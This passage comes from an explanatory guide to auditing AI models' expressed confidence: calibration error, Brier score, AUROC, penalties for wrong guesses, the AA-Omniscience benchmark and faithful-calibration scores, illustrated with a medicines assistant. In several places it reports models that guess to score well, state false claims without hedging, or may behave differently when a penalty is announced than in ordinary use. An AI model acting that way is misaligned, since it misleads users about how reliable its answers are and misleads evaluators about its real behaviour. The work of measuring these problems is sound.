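|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 540 | 90% | 5 points |
| 75% | 300 | 195 | 65% | 10 points |
| 50% | 100 | 45 | 45% | 5 points |
| All (average 84.5%) | 1,000 | 780 | 78% | 6.5 points |

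The assistant is overconfident at every confidence level, most of all at 75%. Its confidence is still useful, because the claims it makes with 95% confidence are true twice as often as those it makes with 50% confidence.

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of claims at each level. It ignores the direction of the gaps:

0.6 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.065.

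The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, judges each claim separately. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0. A true claim at 95% adds only 0.05², or 0.0025, while a false one adds 0.95², or 0.9025. The totals are:

- at 95%: 540 × 0.0025 + 60 × 0.9025 = 55.5
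- at 75%: 195 × 0.0625 + 105 × 0.5625 = 71.25
- at 50%: 100 × 0.25 = 25

Dividing the sum, 151.75, by 1,000 gives a Brier score of about 0.152. Lower is better, and zero is perfect.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates true claims from false ones. It is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim has higher confidence than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counted as half. The AUROC is 0.5 if confidence ranks claims no better than chance and 1 if every true claim ranks above every false one.

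Here there are 780 × 220 = 171,600 possible pairs. The true claim has the higher confidence in 97,125 of them (540 × 160 + 195 × 55), and the two are equal in 55,350. The AUROC is therefore

(97,125 + 55,350 / 2) / 171,600 ≈ 0.73.

Now compare an assistant that makes the same claims but gives 78% confidence to all of them, and another that keeps the original three groups but lowers its confidence to match their accuracy:

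| Confidence given | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95%, 75% or 50% | 0.065 | 0.152 | 0.73 |
| 78% for every claim | 0 | 0.172 | 0.50 |
| 90%, 65% or 45% for the same groups | 0 | 0.147 | 0.73 |

The assistant that always gives 78% has no calibration error, but its confidence doesn't help a reader tell which claims to doubt. In the last row, relabelling the groups removes the calibration error but leaves the AUROC unchanged, because the claims stay in the same order. Overconfidence is therefore fairly easy to correct once someone has measured it, but poor discrimination is harder to fix because the assistant needs better information about which claims are wrong.

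An assistant can also have a perfect AUROC and still be poorly calibrated. If it gave 60% confidence to every true claim and 50% to every false one, its AUROC would be 1 and its calibration error would be 0.42.

The Brier score reflects both properties, but it also depends on how many claims are true. In the original audit, an assistant that gave 95% to every claim would score 0.0475, far better than 0.152, without separating any true claims from false ones. Auditors should compare Brier scores only on the same claims, and should also publish the score that a constant confidence would get. Here that baseline is 0.172, so the assistant's 0.152 is only about 12% better.

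An auditor should therefore always report calibration error and AUROC together, along with the reliability table and the overall share of true claims. Calibration error and AUROC ranked methods differently in Tao and colleagues' tests of short factual questions. When Qwen3-235B, an open model, was told to hedge, the confidence expressed in its wording had a calibration error of 0.19 and an AUROC of 0.70. Confidence calculated from its word probabilities had a worse calibration error, 0.43, but a better AUROC, 0.78.

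Evaluators should also report how they score abstentions. Tao and colleagues leave them out of the calibration error but count them as zero confidence in the AUROC, so declining to answer can improve a model's discrimination without affecting its calibration.

### What can distort the results

Assistants state most claims flatly, so few claims have low confidence. With 100 claims at 50% confidence, the margin of error on their accuracy is nearly 10 percentage points, so the 5-point gap could be due to chance. The margins at 95% and 75% are about 2.4 and 5.4 points, so those gaps are more convincing. The auditor can check extra low-confidence claims and then weight each confidence level by its share of all claims.

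Chance also makes the calibration error too high on average, because gaps in opposite directions don't cancel out. A perfectly calibrated assistant with the same mix of confidence levels would score about 0.014 on 1,000 claims and about 0.04 on 100. An assistant tested on fewer claims can therefore look worse calibrated than an equally good one tested on more.

When confidence can take any value, as it does with a mapper, the auditor has to group claims into ranges, or bins, and the choice of bins can change the result. Suppose 200 claims have 72% confidence and 82% of them are true, while another 200 have 88% confidence and 78% are true. A single bin from 70% to 90% has an average confidence of 80% and an accuracy of 80%, so the calibration error is zero. Splitting that bin at 80% raises the error to 0.10. Very narrow bins can overstate the error because each contains too few claims. The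 auditor should choose the bins before seeing the verdicts and check whether another reasonable choice changes the conclusion. The Brier score and AUROC don't need bins.

Errors also cluster within answers. If the 1,000 claims came from 100 answers, each with six claims at 95% confidence, and errors within an answer had the correlation of 0.1 used earlier, the margin of error for the 95% claims would grow from 2.4 to 2.9 points.

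Clustering also affects what the AUROC means. An assistant may hedge everything it writes about rare drugs and nothing it writes about aspirin. If it makes more mistakes about rare drugs, its AUROC will be good, even though its hedges don't show which claims within an answer are false. A second AUROC that compares only claims from the same answer is worth calculating, because someone reading a single answer needs to know which of its claims to doubt.

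Checkers' mistakes can make a well-calibrated assistant seem overconfident or underconfident. Suppose an assistant assigns 95% confidence to 600 claims and exactly 95% are true, but the checkers wrongly reject 5% of true claims and accept 20% of false ones. They will mark about 91% of the claims as true, so the assistant will seem overconfident by nearly 4 points. If the assistant were 50% confident and half the claims were true, the same checkers would mark 57.5% as true, and it would seem underconfident.

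Missed errors can also hide overconfidence. In the reliability table, 60 of the 600 claims made with 95% confidence are wrong. If the experts found only half of those errors, roughly the share of planted errors that the DeepFact experts caught, they would accept 570 claims, or 95%, and the assistant's calibration at that level would look perfect. Hidden test claims would help expose this problem.

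Finally, opposite errors can cancel out in an average. Suppose the assistant gives 80% confidence to 200 claims about common painkillers and 200 about drug interactions, and 95% of the painkiller claims are true but only 65% of the interaction claims are. Overall, 80% are true and the calibration error is zero, even though the assistant's confidence is too low for painkillers and too high for interactions. A separate reliability table for each important subject would show both errors.

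### Making a wrong guess cost something

These measures need a confidence level for every claim, but most benchmarks record only whether an answer is right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this rewards guessing. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined scored answers this way. The tenth, WildBench, uses a rubric that may still rank "I don't know" below an answer containing a hallucination.

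They propose announcing a threshold *t* with each question. The instructions tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t* / (1 − *t*) points. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, then

expected score = *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* / (1 − *t*),

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 points. (The paper gives the penalty for this threshold as 2, apparently by mistake.) An answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so the model should give it. At 60%, the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, and the model should abstain.

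Suppose the 1,000 claims were answers to 1,000 separate questions, and the assistant could decline the ones it was least sure of:

| Answers given | Right | Wrong | Declined | Ordinary score | Score at *t* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 780 | 220 | 0 | 780 | 120 |
| Those at 75% or 95% | 735 | 165 | 100 | 735 | 240 |
| Only those at 95% | 540 | 60 | 400 | 540 | 360 |

The two scoring rules rank the strategies in opposite order. The threshold also penalizes overconfidence. The assistant would break even on the 300 answers it gave at 75% confidence if 75% of them were right, but only 65% are, so it loses 120 points.

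Some exams, including India's JEE engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT, have used similar penalties. Many hallucination tests also penalise wrong answers, but Kalai and colleagues point out that these tests usually don't tell the model how large the penalty is. A cautious model then does better than a bold one if the penalty is high, and worse if it is low. When the threshold is announced, one model can do best at every setting. An auditor can ask the same questions with thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90% and check whether the model declines more often as the threshold rises, and whether enough of the answers it still gives are right.

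One objection to this proposal is that the right penalty depends on the harm a mistake would do, which is different for a dose of digoxin and the date of a football match. Kalai and colleagues agree that a penalty based on real harm would be ideal but consider it impractical, and argue that even an arbitrary threshold is fair if the model is told what it is. However, being fair to models doesn't make the resulting score a good measure of safety for patients.

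Announcing a threshold, like instructing a model to hedge, can change the behaviour the auditor wants to measure. A model that abstains sensibly when a mistake loses it three points may still guess in ordinary use.

The rule is also hard to apply to long answers. Kalai and colleagues suggest treating an answer with any falsehood as an error, but acknowledge that it would be natural to count degrees of hallucination. Scoring each claim separately would bring back the problem of padding. Because the rule has only three outcomes, it also cannot account for a useful hedge such as "I think pravastatin is less affected".

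Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing maximises an ordinary accuracy score, and developers who train models to do well on benchmarks plausibly encourage guessing. But Kalai and colleagues don't report an experiment in which a change of scoring made a model hallucinate less, so it is unknown how much scoring contributes to hallucination.

### AA-Omniscience

The best-known benchmark that penalises guessing is *AA-Omniscience*, from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The original version, from November 2025, has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, science and the humanities. An automated system based on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and kept those that were hard for leading models. The models being tested have no web access. They are told to give just the answer, and that admitting ignorance is better than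 being wrong.

The main score subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. This is the same as Kalai and colleagues' rule with a threshold of 50%, except that the instructions don't mention the penalty. A model that declined every question would score zero, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models in the original test. Artificial Analysis acknowledges this weakness and suggests a future version could deduct only half a point for a wrong answer.

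The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, which, as mentioned earlier, leaves correct answers out of the denominator:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly correct + declined).

The hallucination rate measures what a model does when it doesn't have the right answer, not how often its answers are wrong. For the three strategies in the table above, the rate would be 100%, 62% and 13%, although the assistant's knowledge is the same in each case. A model that answered 99% of questions correctly and got the other 1% wrong would also have a hallucination rate of 100%.

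The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, dates from October 2026. It leaves out questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower than before even though they have not got worse. Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest effort setting leads with a score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. The gap between these figures implies that it gets about 12% of all questions wrong. Its implied hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the 21% of questions it doesn't answer correctly, is roughly 57%.

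Two Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest rates, at 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8%. On the previous version of *AA-Omniscience*, as of September 2026, another tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, at 1%. Small models usually store far fewer facts, so a low rate may mean only that they decline most questions. A model that answered 5% of questions correctly and had a rate of 8% would still give more wrong answers than right ones.

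Accuracy and the hallucination rate are therefore best read together. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a broader index of model ability that gives accuracy a weight of 10% and avoiding hallucinations a weight of 5%. Version 1.1 of the benchmark has 3,000 questions, and each model answers them once. This gives a margin of error of about 1.5 points for Fable's accuracy. The margin for its hallucination rate is about 4 points, because only about 630 questions enter the calculation.

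Results can also vary by subject. In the original test, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best overall score and led in law, but Grok 4 led in health and GPT-5.1 led in business. These models are now old, but someone auditing an assistant that answers questions about medicines should still look at the health score rather than the overall score.

AA-Omniscience tests short answers such as names, dates and numbers. If a model says it doesn't know but suggests two candidates, one of them correct, the grader is instructed to mark the reply as "not attempted". A good score therefore shows that a model can choose between answering and abstaining, but not that it hedges the right claims in a long answer.

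### Calibrating the wording itself

In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024), Neil Band and colleagues at Stanford tried to train a model to express doubt properly in long responses. They judged a response by the probabilities a reader would assign to possible answers to a related question after reading it. Those probabilities should match how often the answers are right.

Researchers first taught Llama 2 7B, a small open model, to include statements such as "I estimate a 30% chance of..." in its paragraphs. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model more when simulated readers made better forecasts from its text. The trained model was better calibrated than versions trained only for factual accuracy, and about as accurate. The improvement carried over to scientific and biomedical questions and to biographies. The model is long out of date, but judging an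 answer by what readers conclude from it is still a sensible approach for long text.

A newer method leaves the model unchanged and rewrites its answers. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, describe a system that works in four steps:

1. The model answers a question 20 times. Another model groups the answers by meaning and takes one from the largest group.
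2. The system estimates the confidence of that answer from its wording, from the probabilities of its words, or from how many of the 20 answers agree.
3. A curve fitted to questions with known answers corrects the estimate. If answers at 90% confidence were right only 60% of the time, the curve would lower 90% to about 60%.
4. The system finds five hedging phrases that convey roughly the corrected confidence, and a model rewrites the answer with their help.

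Yeh and colleagues tested this on five open models and three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions), SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). They fitted the curve to the first 30% of each benchmark and tested the system on the rest. Averaged over the five models, the results were:

| | MMLU | SQuAD 2.0 | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Calibration error** | | | |
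| Original answers | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| Model told to hedge if unsure | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Rewritten, using the original wording | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Rewritten, using agreement among 20 answers | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| **AUROC** | | | |
| Original answers | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Model told to hedge if unsure | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Rewritten, using the original wording | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
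| Rewritten, using agreement among 20 answers | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.66 |

Telling the models to hedge hardly reduced the calibration error. Rewriting reduced it much more, but the third row of each group shows why calibration error should be read alongside AUROC. On SQuAD 2.0, using the original wording cut the calibration error by 43%, while the AUROC stayed at chance. The wording contained no information about which answers were right, so the correction could do little more than move the confidence in every answer towards the average accuracy, much like the assistant that gives 78% to every claim.

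Agreement among the 20 answers, a form of internal confidence, did add new information and raised the AUROC on all three benchmarks. But even 0.66 is modest, and generating 20 answers to every question takes a lot of compute.

A correction fitted to one subject may also be too weak for another. When confidence was measured by agreement among answers, the curve fitted to MMLU cut the calibration error on SQuAD 2.0 by 31%, while SQuAD's own curve cut it by 59%. By that measure, the models were overconfident by about 18 points on MMLU and 33 on SQuAD 2.0, so the MMLU curve lowered their confidence too little. Similarly, a developer who corrected the medicines assistant's confidence using questions about painkillers could lower it too little for questions about drug interactions.

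Yeh and colleagues also account for disagreement between readers. In their version of the Brier score, each claim scores the squared difference between the average reading and the outcome, plus the variance of the readings. If readers take "probably" to mean 75% on average, with a standard deviation of 15 points, a true claim scores 0.25² + 0.15² = 0.085 instead of 0.0625. The variance term penalises vague wording even when the claim is false, although a false claim that every reader takes as nearly certain is arguably worse than one that divides them. Yeh and colleagues therefore propose another measure, Faithfulness Divergence, which gives the highest penalty to errors that readers agree sound confident. They intend it as a diagnostic to use alongside calibration error, not as a training target.

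The gains may be smaller with real readers. The same three small language models rated both the hedging phrases that the system chose from and how confident the answers sounded, so the rewritten answers could fit those models' ratings better than people's. The models' ratings did correlate well with human ratings (0.85), but this was measured on Tao and colleagues' sentences, after the ratings that differed most from the average had been removed.

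The answers were also at most one sentence long. The system adjusts the confidence of a whole answer, so an answer about simvastatin and grapefruit juice would first have to be split into claims, each with its own estimate and hedge. A paragraph with a different hedge in every sentence might be well calibrated but tiring to read, and Yeh and colleagues did not test whether people would make better decisions after reading one.

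## Testing whether stated doubt matches what the model knows

An assistant can sound sure of a claim that it would contradict if someone asked the question again. A reliability table would not reveal this, because it compares the assistant's wording with the facts. To find out whether the assistant sounds as sure as it is, the auditor has to compare the wording with internal confidence, the certainty estimated from the model itself. Researchers call a match between the two faithful calibration. ("Faithful" here refers to the model's own state, not to a source document.)

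Each claim falls into one of four cases:

| | Sounds sure | Hedged |
|---|---|---|
| **High internal confidence** | "Digoxin slows the heart." The model says so all 20 times it is asked. | "I think digoxin slows the heart." The model says so all 20 times, so the hedge is unnecessary. |
| **Low internal confidence** | "Sydney Smith isolated digoxin in 1930." Asked again, the model gives five different years. | "Sydney Smith may have isolated digoxin in 1930." Asked again, the model gives five different years. |

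The flat statement about the heart and the hedged one about the date match the model's internal confidence, and the other two do not. This match does not depend on whether the claims are true. Smith did isolate digoxin in 1930, but a model that gives a different year each time is guessing, even when it gives the right one. An assistant that flatly tells everyone that the FDA's advice on ibuprofen in pregnancy starts at week 30 is wrong every time, but its wording still matches its internal confidence.

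In their 2026 paper, Yona and colleagues call confident errors of this kind "honest mistakes" and argue that only more knowledge can remove them.

### Estimating internal confidence

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the chosen letter is a direct measure of confidence. For a claim in a long answer, the auditor has to find the tokens that express it and combine their probabilities, for example by averaging them. But these probabilities also reflect uncertainty about how to phrase the claim. If a model gives "1,200 mg" a probability of 55% and "1.2 g" a probability of 40%, its confidence in the dose is 95%, but the wording it chose has a probability of only 55%.

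In Terranova and colleagues' tests, token probabilities were the best-calibrated measure on multiple-choice questions. But when the researchers removed the answer options, the average token probability had a calibration error of 0.54, slightly worse than the 0.49 for the confidence conveyed by the models' wording. Token probabilities are also unavailable for many commercial models.

Another method is to ask the model whether its own claim is true. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had models answer a question and then judge the answer true or false. The confidence score, P(True), is the probability the model assigns to "true", not a percentage it writes down. Larger models judged their answers better, and showing a model several of its own alternative answers first also helped. The method adapts easily to long answers because the auditor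 can submit one claim at a time. But like any grader without search, the model will probably approve a false claim that it gives every time.

Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict from the question alone whether they would answer correctly. The predictions were good on familiar kinds of task and poorly calibrated on new ones. Two models of similar ability each predicted their own results somewhat better than the other's, which suggests that the predictions reflected more than the difficulty of the question.

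An outside auditor can usually ask the same question again, perhaps 20 times, and count how often the claim recurs. With long answers, the count depends on how the auditor treats answers that don't mention the claim. Suppose 12 of the 20 repeat it, two contradict it and six leave it out:

| Rule | Internal confidence |
|---|---|
| Count only the answers that repeat the claim | 60% |
| Give half credit to answers that leave it out | 75% |
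| Subtract only the answers that contradict it | 90% |

Any of these could be reasonable, but the auditor has to choose one in advance. A share of 60% from 20 answers also has a margin of error of about 21 points. For the medicines audit, this method would take 4,000 extra answers and 40,000 comparisons between a claim and an answer. The auditor should leave the temperature at its normal setting, because a very low one makes the answers agree whether or not the model has learned the fact. If the assistant searches the web, its answers may agree only because each search found the same page.

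Semantic entropy, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, measures how widely repeated answers differ in meaning. Suppose ten answers about the daily limit for ibuprofen say "1,200 mg" four times, "1.2 g" three times, "six 200 mg tablets" twice and "2,400 mg" once. If *p* is the share of answers in each group, then

entropy = −Σ *p* ln *p*.

Entropy is zero when all the answers agree. The answers form four groups when sorted by wording, with an entropy of 1.28. Sorting them by meaning instead puts nine in one group and one in another, which lowers the entropy to 0.33.

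For long answers, Farquhar and colleagues split the text into claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and measured the entropy of fresh answers to those questions. Low entropy does not always support the claim, because the fresh answers can agree with each other but not with the claim. If the long answer gave the 2,400 mg limit, for example, the entropy would still be a low 0.33. The auditor should also check how many of the fresh answers agree with the claim.

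### Questioning each claim separately

Having a model generate a long answer several times can make it look more certain than it is, because each sentence has to fit the ones before it. *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) gives the example of a biography in which the model gets a historical figure's profession wrong and then invents a life to match. New biographies of the same person are very similar, but the model gives inconsistent answers when asked only about the profession.

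Their method, Interrogative Uncertainty Quantification, looks for this kind of doubt:

1. The model writes five long answers to the same question and splits them into claims.
2. It turns each claim into as many as three short questions, such as "What was this person's profession?"
3. It answers each short question three times in a separate session, without seeing the long answer.
4. It estimates how far the short answers contradict the claim and the claims before it.
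5. The final score combines this estimate with the share of long answers that support the claim. Doubt about one claim also lowers confidence in the claims that follow it, though the effect fades with distance.

Fan and colleagues tested how well the scores separated true claims from false ones, using biographies of 50 people and answers on 50 other topics. These are the AUROCs, averaged over the models:

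| Measure | Biographies | Other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities (best of three methods) | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Share of long answers that support the claim | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| IUQ | 0.86 | 0.74 |

Most of the improvement over token probabilities comes from repeating the long answer, and the short questions add two or three points. That gain may not justify the extra computation in every audit, since GPT-4o's 485 long answers led to about 61,000 short ones. The labels are also uncertain, because GPT-4o labelled the claims by comparing them with Wikipedia, and no expert checked the facts.

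Inconsistent short answers are evidence that the model was unsure of the person's profession. They are not evidence that it knew the right one.

### The faithful calibration score

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) proposed a score for the match between wording and internal confidence in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* Each sentence or claim gets a decisiveness rating from 0 to 1 for how sure it sounds, and an internal confidence from 0 to 1. Then

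score = 1 − the average gap between decisiveness and internal confidence.

Take three sentences about digoxin:

| Sentence | Decisiveness | Internal confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digoxin slows the heart. | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Sydney Smith isolated it in 1930. | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| It may work less well in people with an overactive thyroid. | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The average gap is 0.7 / 3, or about 0.23, so the score is about 0.77. That score looks fairly good even though one sentence in three badly misrepresents the model's confidence. The average also doesn't show whether the assistant sounds too sure or not sure enough, so the auditor should publish the number of large gaps in each direction.

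The score can also be high just because the questions are easy. Suppose an assistant never hedges and has an internal confidence of 0.9 on 900 answers, 0.5 on 50 and 0.1 on another 50. Its decisiveness is always 1, so its score equals its average internal confidence, 0.84. To correct for this, Yona and colleagues divide the answers into ten levels of internal confidence, calculate the score at each level and give every level equal weight. With only the three levels in this example, the score would be (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.5.

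They describe 0.5 as the baseline score for an assistant whose wording ignores its internal confidence. That is right for an assistant that never hedges, but one that hedged every claim to a decisiveness of 0.5 would score 0.75, because 0.5 is on average only 0.25 away from confidence levels spread evenly between 0 and 1. An auditor should therefore also report the correlation between decisiveness and internal confidence, which would show that these hedges carry no information.

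### How well models have done

Using this score, Yona and colleagues tested models from the Gemini, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 families, all now very old, on short factual questions. With an ordinary prompt, the models scored between 0.52 and 0.57 and never hedged, even when their answers to the same question conflicted. Telling them to hedge when uncertain raised the best score to 0.70, which Gemini Ultra reached on questions about people and works, many of them obscure. However, the models' decisiveness correlated only weakly with their internal confidence, so they often hedged claims they were sure of and stated doubtful ones without hedging.

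*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 16 models and ten sets of questions. Without special instructions, the models' average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. Asking the models to express uncertainty raised the scores somewhat, and the exact wording of the request made little difference.

MetaFaith is a way of writing better prompts. In its most effective version, the prompt describes the model as highly aware of its own confidence and gives examples of hedging language. It raised average scores by as much as 0.30, and in 83% of comparisons, human judges preferred the resulting answers to those from a simple request for hedging.

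It is less clear that the description of self-awareness made the models report their confidence more accurately. When Liu and colleagues removed it and kept the hedging examples, four models still achieved between half and nearly four-fifths of the improvement over the simple request. The best score in that comparison was 0.75, which a model could also get by hedging everything equally.

Liu and colleagues also conclude that methods designed to match confidence to accuracy can make wording less faithful. With two such methods, scores fell to between 0.10 and 0.29. But if all ten confidence levels contain answers and count equally, the score cannot fall below 0.25. The lowest scores therefore suggest that some levels were empty, which makes those scores hard to compare with the others.

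These tests interpret hedges as people do. But a model could have its own use for "perhaps", such as saying it whenever its internal confidence is about 80%, and a reader who knew this could still rely on it. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) investigated this by calculating the average internal confidence behind each hedge for 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and checking whether it stayed the same on new questions.

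The averages were off by 8 to 16 points within one set of questions and by 12 to 29 points across different sets. GPT-5's error rose from 11 to 26 points. The hedges also had similar averages, so a model's choice of "possibly" over "probably" was a weak sign of its confidence. Most models ranked the hedges fairly consistently, but largely because the ranking included sentences with no hedge. Without those sentences, the correlation between Qwen3-32B's rankings on different sets fell from 0.88 to 0.27.

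When Liu and Cohan tried a self-awareness prompt adapted from MetaFaith on four models, the averages for different hedges moved even closer together. This fits the suspicion that such prompts partly encourage hedging in general. Ulmer and colleagues found that five commercial models' use of hedges also depended heavily on the field and the conversation. An assistant might hedge an answer about medicines mainly because medical writing contains many hedges.

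### Confident falsehoods and hidden knowledge

A model can repeat a claim 20 times out of 20 and still be wrong. Yona and colleagues cite several 2025 studies, including one by Simhi and colleagues, that found models making factual errors with high internal confidence. They also reviewed how well confidence measures separate right answers from wrong ones, and found AUROCs mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task.

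Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that got 25% of questions wrong, with an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce its error rate to 5% by declining doubtful questions, it had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, it still had to withhold about 28%. Other researchers believe that models contain better information about what is true and that improved methods will extract it. Yona and colleagues doubt that this applies to the full range of obscure facts.

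Expert verdicts are what reveal the confident errors. Suppose the auditor measures internal confidence for all 2,000 claims in the medicines audit and combines it with the pharmacists' verdicts:

| | High internal confidence | Low internal confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims | 1,750 | 150 | 1,900 |
| False claims | 45 | 55 | 100 |
| Total | 1,795 | 205 | 2,000 |

If an assistant's wording perfectly matched its internal confidence, it would hedge 205 claims, of which 27% are false, so its hedges would be a useful warning. But it would also state 45 false claims without any doubt, and an auditor without the verdicts could not tell them apart from the 1,750 true claims stated the same way. An assistant could therefore get a perfect faithful calibration score and still state a dangerous error, such as a tenfold overdose of digoxin, without hedging.

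Some of the 45 may be errors the model makes even though it has the correct information, like those in Simhi and colleagues' 2024 tests. The auditor can look for such cases by asking about each confident error in several other ways, in new conversations and without suggesting the answer. For example, the auditor could ask "From which week of pregnancy does the FDA advise against ibuprofen?" rather than "Doesn't the FDA's advice start at week 20?", which could lead the model to agree.

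One correct answer could be luck, so the auditor should count a fact as known only if the model gets it right on every attempt with at least one of the new wordings. If the model passes for 15 of the 45 errors, the developer can work on why it got those wrong originally despite having the information. For the other 30, the model probably needs new or corrected information, although an untried wording might still have produced the right answer. The auditor should also reword questions about some of the true claims. If the model gets many of those wrong, its original answers may have depended on the wording, and its high internal confidence on that subject is weaker evidence of knowledge than it seemed.
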